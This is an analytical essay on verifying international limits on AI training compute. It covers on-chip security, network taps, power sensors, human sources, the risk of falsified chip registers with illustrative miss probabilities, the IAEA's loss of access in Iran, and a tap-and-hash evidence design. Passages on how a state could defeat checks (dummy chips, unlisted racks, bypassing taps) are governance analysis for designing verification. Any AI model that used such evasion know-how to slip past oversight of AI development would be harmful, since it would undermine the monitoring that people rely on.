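To enforce a ban on possession, a verifier would need checks on models as well as chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or devices that monitor traffic between chips, might let a verifier confirm that a declared model stays contained. Its weights could be kept encrypted so that only approved chips could decrypt them. This might protect models whose developers had secured them in time, but it would not help with models that anyone can already download.

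When no single check covers every route, analysts can look for the smallest group of checks that does. Mathematicians call the steps this group covers a cut, because removing them would separate the start of the network from its end. For the compute limit, a cut can consist of three steps: using accelerator time in declared data centres, at hidden sites and on rented machines. A verifier could cover these with workload checks inside declared data centres, a search for hidden sites, and monitoring of trade and cloud contracts. This guarantees only that every route has a check, and all three checks might still depend on the same thing.

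### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. To do so, a layer has to both check what a state has declared and rule out undeclared computing.

One layer uses security features inside the accelerators. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could make the chip keep a signed record of its work. The record might certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Chips could also refuse to run prohibited work, which would make a hidden cluster useless to a violator. But the verifier would have to trust hardware that the other state owns and may have designed, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop in 2020. Owners usually can't repair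 a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two more layers use separate devices that the verifier attaches to the state's equipment. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and the verifier compares it with what the declared work should have produced. The traffic must be unencrypted or the verifier must have a key to decrypt it, and manufacturers would have to redesign some equipment before taps could reach all the traffic.

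Analog sensors measure things like the power a chip draws. The verifier repeats random pieces of the declared work on computers it trusts, estimates how much chip time and power all the declared work should have taken, and compares this with the readings. If the jobs seem unusually slow or the chips draw more power than estimated, the chips may also be doing undeclared work. The estimates are imprecise, so a small undeclared run could fit inside the margin of error.

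Taps and sensors can't reveal a cluster that has none attached, so both layers need another measure to rule out hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could track chips from the factory to their destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Alternatively, manufacturers could put the chips in tamper-proof servers that will not run prohibited work.

The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, which makes it harder for a government to silence the employees. The verifier would also interview employees and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. National intelligence agencies would recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers, all of which they could do without the other state's cooperation.

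Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". The layers work in very different ways, and some can protect others. For instance, swapping a compromised design into a chip factory to defeat the on-chip layer would normally involve paperwork and several approvals, so someone on the staff might report it. But the layers also share some needs. The table is an interpretation of how Baker and colleagues describe them.

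| Layer | Chip register | Evidence capture | Trusted hardware | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | To bring in older chips | Chips' own records | The state's own chips | To check for tampering |
| Network taps | To rule out hidden clusters | Taps | Taps and analysis computers | To install and inspect taps |
| Analog sensors | To rule out hidden clusters | Sensors | Sensors and analysis computers | To install and inspect sensors |
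| Whistleblowers | No | No | No | To meet employees |
| Interviews | No | No | No | To question employees |
| National intelligence | No | No | No | No |

The three technical layers all need a way to locate the chips, as well as secure hardware and software. Baker and colleagues note that the layers face similar security problems, which may have shared solutions. A shared solution would save work, but a flaw in it could affect every layer that used it. If new training methods let a state train a large model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, none of the three layers would detect it, because they monitor specialised AI chips.

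The layers that rely on people mostly rely on the same people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a team that size had a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation, independently of the others, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did. With a team of 30, the chance would be 14%. The government would pick those 30 for loyalty and probably keep them under surveillance, which would make disclosure less likely in all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that the teams could shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

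### When the register is false

The table uses invented figures to show how much a shared dependency can matter. It gives the probability that each of five checks misses a violation on four of the routes, with a dash where a check doesn't cover the route. Trade monitoring includes the records of foreign cloud companies, and the human sources check combines whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

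| Check | Declared chips moved to a hidden site | Secret run in a declared data centre | Hidden site with smuggled chips | Computing rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Workload checks | – | 0.3 | – | – |
| Site search | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | – |
| Trade monitoring | – | – | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Human sources | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the checks fail independently, as the Jülich model assumes, the chance that the verifier misses a violation is the product of the figures in that violation's column. For declared chips moved to a hidden site, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17%.

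A state might persuade the verifier to accept a false register by listing chips that are no longer there and putting dummies in their place, or by leaving whole racks off the list. The register then can't expose the violation, and it misleads inspectors doing other checks, which in the worst case makes workload checks and site searches worthless. Inspectors checking workloads add up the hours of the listed chips, and the total balances because it leaves out the unlisted racks. Inspectors searching for hidden sites have no missing chips to look for and no idea how large a building to expect.

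| Situation | Declared chips moved to a hidden site | Secret run in a declared data centre | Hidden site with smuggled chips | Computing rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks fail independently | 17% | 21% | 15% | 35% |
| The verifier loses its human sources | 24% | 30% | 21% | 50% |
| A false register also blinds workload checks and site search | 70% | 70% | 49% | 35% |

A false register more than triples the chance of a miss on three of the four routes, including the secret run in a declared data centre, which the register doesn't cover directly. Losing the human sources raises the chance of a miss by less than half. If the verifier ranked its checks by the number of routes they cover, it would overlook this difference, because human sources cover all four routes and the register covers only two. It would protect its human sources first and treat the register as no more important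 than site searches or trade monitoring.

The IAEA has published the considerations it uses to set its priorities, and one of them is the number of paths that an objective covers. The table instead counts the paths that each check covers. None of the published considerations is about whether one check relies on another, so a verifier who adopted them for AI would have to add that.

Assuming independence can also lead a verifier to spend money in the wrong place. If the checks fail independently, rented computing is the weakest point, so the verifier would probably improve its trade monitoring. If this cut the miss probability for rented computing from 0.5 to 0.3, a violator's best chance of escaping would fall from 35% to 21%. If the register is false, however, the violator's best chance would stay at 70%, because it would train the model at home.

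These results depend on the figures used, and other figures would make human sources more important. If human sources missed only 20% of violations, losing them would do more damage on every route than a false register would. Outsiders exposed four of the six hidden nuclear programmes considered earlier, which might justify a miss rate below 0.7, although that record leaves out programmes that nobody exposed.

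A false register may also be unlikely, or only partly misleading. If it made workload checks and site searches half as likely to succeed, the figures for the first three routes would be 56%, 46% and 39% instead of 70%, 70% and 49%. But with the original figures, even a 14% to 18% chance of a false register does as much harm on those routes, on average, as the certain loss of all human sources.

### Iran since June 2025

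More layers depend on access than on anything else, and the IAEA has lost most of its access in Iran. Before June 2025, it inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Israel attacked several of these facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution asking for regular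 reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again halted its work. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. The UK government complained in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Iran allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the period covered by the IAEA's next report. In September, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors were able to visit Bushehr in September, but no other site.

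Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, reported on 13 November 2026 that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. By then, the IAEA had been without "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material is and how much there is, which inspectors maintain with measurements, seals and cameras.

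The missing material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's timeliness goal for such material is one month, and by November inspectors had gone about 17 months without verifying it.

Physical inventories, design checks and operator reports are formally separate measures, but they all require Iran to let inspectors in or send them information. Bomb damage only partly explains the inspectors' loss of access. According to the IAEA, the attacks of June 2025 did not affect 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, but a year later inspectors had recent access only to Bushehr.

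Some of the gaps are older. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have since had no access to the workshops where it makes and assembles centrifuges, so the IAEA doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. This makes the loss of the uranium more serious, because uranium at 60% needs relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and a state could do that at a secret plant with centrifuges that inspectors had not counted. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan.

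The IAEA could still use satellite images, because they need no permission from Iran. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked to go inside. Harack and colleagues expect a similar limit for AI, where states can watch each other's investments in chips and power plants but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing.

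Losing access for a month would matter more with chips than with uranium. When inspectors return to a uranium store, they can measure what is there, and finding all of it would remove much of the doubt about what happened while they were away. But they could find every chip in place even if the chips had been used to train a model during that month.

The IAEA knew at once that it had lost access in Iran, whereas a verifier could rely on a false register for years. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a state is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate. That presumption is hard to apply to Iran, which says that the attacks and the threat of more make normal inspections impossible. The IAEA has said only that it can't rule out diversion.

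### A second check on a different basis

If several checks depend on the register, the verifier needs a second count of the chips that doesn't start from the state's list. It could use a data centre's power supply to estimate how many chips the site could run. It could also use chip makers' sales records, unless the state makes its own chips and could falsify those records too.

Inspectors can also start a sample from either the register or the racks. If they choose entries from the register and look for the chips, they will notice missing ones. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 59 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However large the sample, this method can't find chips that aren't in the register. To find those, inspectors have to walk along the racks, choose chips at random and look them up in the register. Auditors check warehouse stock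 in both directions for the same reason.

To compare a second count with more searching, suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has got a false register past the verifier. With the figures in the earlier table, the verifier then has a 27% chance of missing declared chips the state has moved to a hidden site.

| Extra measure | Chance of missing moved chips | Chance of missing a secret run in a declared data centre |
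|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 31% |
| Better site search (miss probability 0.4 instead of 0.6) | 23% | 31% |
| Second count that exposes three in four false registers | 19% | 23% |

The verifier can also protect the evidence it collects inside data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes keeping the capture of evidence separate from its evaluation. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and presents the design as a working draft. It would operate as follows:

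1. Network taps record the traffic into and out of a group of servers and turn it into hashes, short codes that would change if the data changed.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The state keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the state has to put the matching data into an isolated evaluation system inside the data centre.
4. Computers in that system repeat the work and report whether it followed the rules.

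Because the records survive, the verifier can re-examine them later with better software, and a violator would have to guess what future tests will look for. Each side supplies its own evaluation computer, and a result comes out only if the two agree. The taps would ideally contain several simple processors from different supply chains, each checking the others. The verifier could also demand hashes of the chips' memory contents as a second source of evidence.

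The aim is to avoid any digital device that both sides must trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such devices and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

The whole system still depends on physical security, because guards, cameras or inspections have to make sure that nobody bypasses the taps. A state can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica of the equipment, and an attack that worked at one site might work at every site with the same design. The verifier would also need to know which buildings have servers before it could install taps, so a false register could leave some of them unmonitored.

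If a state expelled the inspectors, the verifier would still have the hashes it had already received and could demand the matching data if it ever returned. But it would learn little about anything the state did after disconnecting the taps.

Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run at full speed would allow a stronger response to a loss of access. The verifier would issue each licence after checking the chip's record of its work. If it lost access and stopped issuing licences, the chips would slow down. Baker and colleagues describe this as a way to make hidden clusters useless, and a government thinking of expelling inspectors would also have to consider the harm to its AI industry. This would work only on chips with secure licensing built in, and almost none exist.

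Few governments would want a foreign verifier to have that much power over their economy. In a milder version, the state would issue its own licences through a few known chips, and the verifier would only monitor the requests. This would make hidden clusters easier to notice, but the state could expel the inspectors and keep issuing licences.

### Intrusion and secrecy

Each additional check costs money and exposes more of what a state wants to keep secret. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million.

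Secrecy is a harder problem, since a device that reads the traffic in a data centre could also steal a model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple design, scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and limit how much information can leave the building. A second device from a different supply chain protects the verifier against a flaw in the first, but it doubles the equipment the state has to examine.

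More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of five checks has a 2% chance of a false alarm at a site in a given year, a compliant site has about a 10% chance of at least one. With a hundred compliant sites, the verifier would have to investigate about ten every year. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that if the verifier were too lenient, violators would pass off real evidence as faults. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds and how much the state has to reveal at each stage.

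The verifier also has to decide how much to publish about its methods. Baker and colleagues note that publishing a design lets both sides test it and find flaws, but also helps a violator plan around it. They suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential, so that a violator can't be sure it has defeated every check.

A register tells other governments where a country's computing is. Baker and colleagues consider the risk that an adversary would use it to choose military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite a similar risk, but both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. A state that could not deter an attack might leave its most valuable data centres off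 the register solely to protect them.

Human sources can put access at risk too. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because states would take on new risks by letting an international verifier do it. But a state may still link a national government's search for information to the inspectors. In 2026, the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could lead IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi wrote to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.
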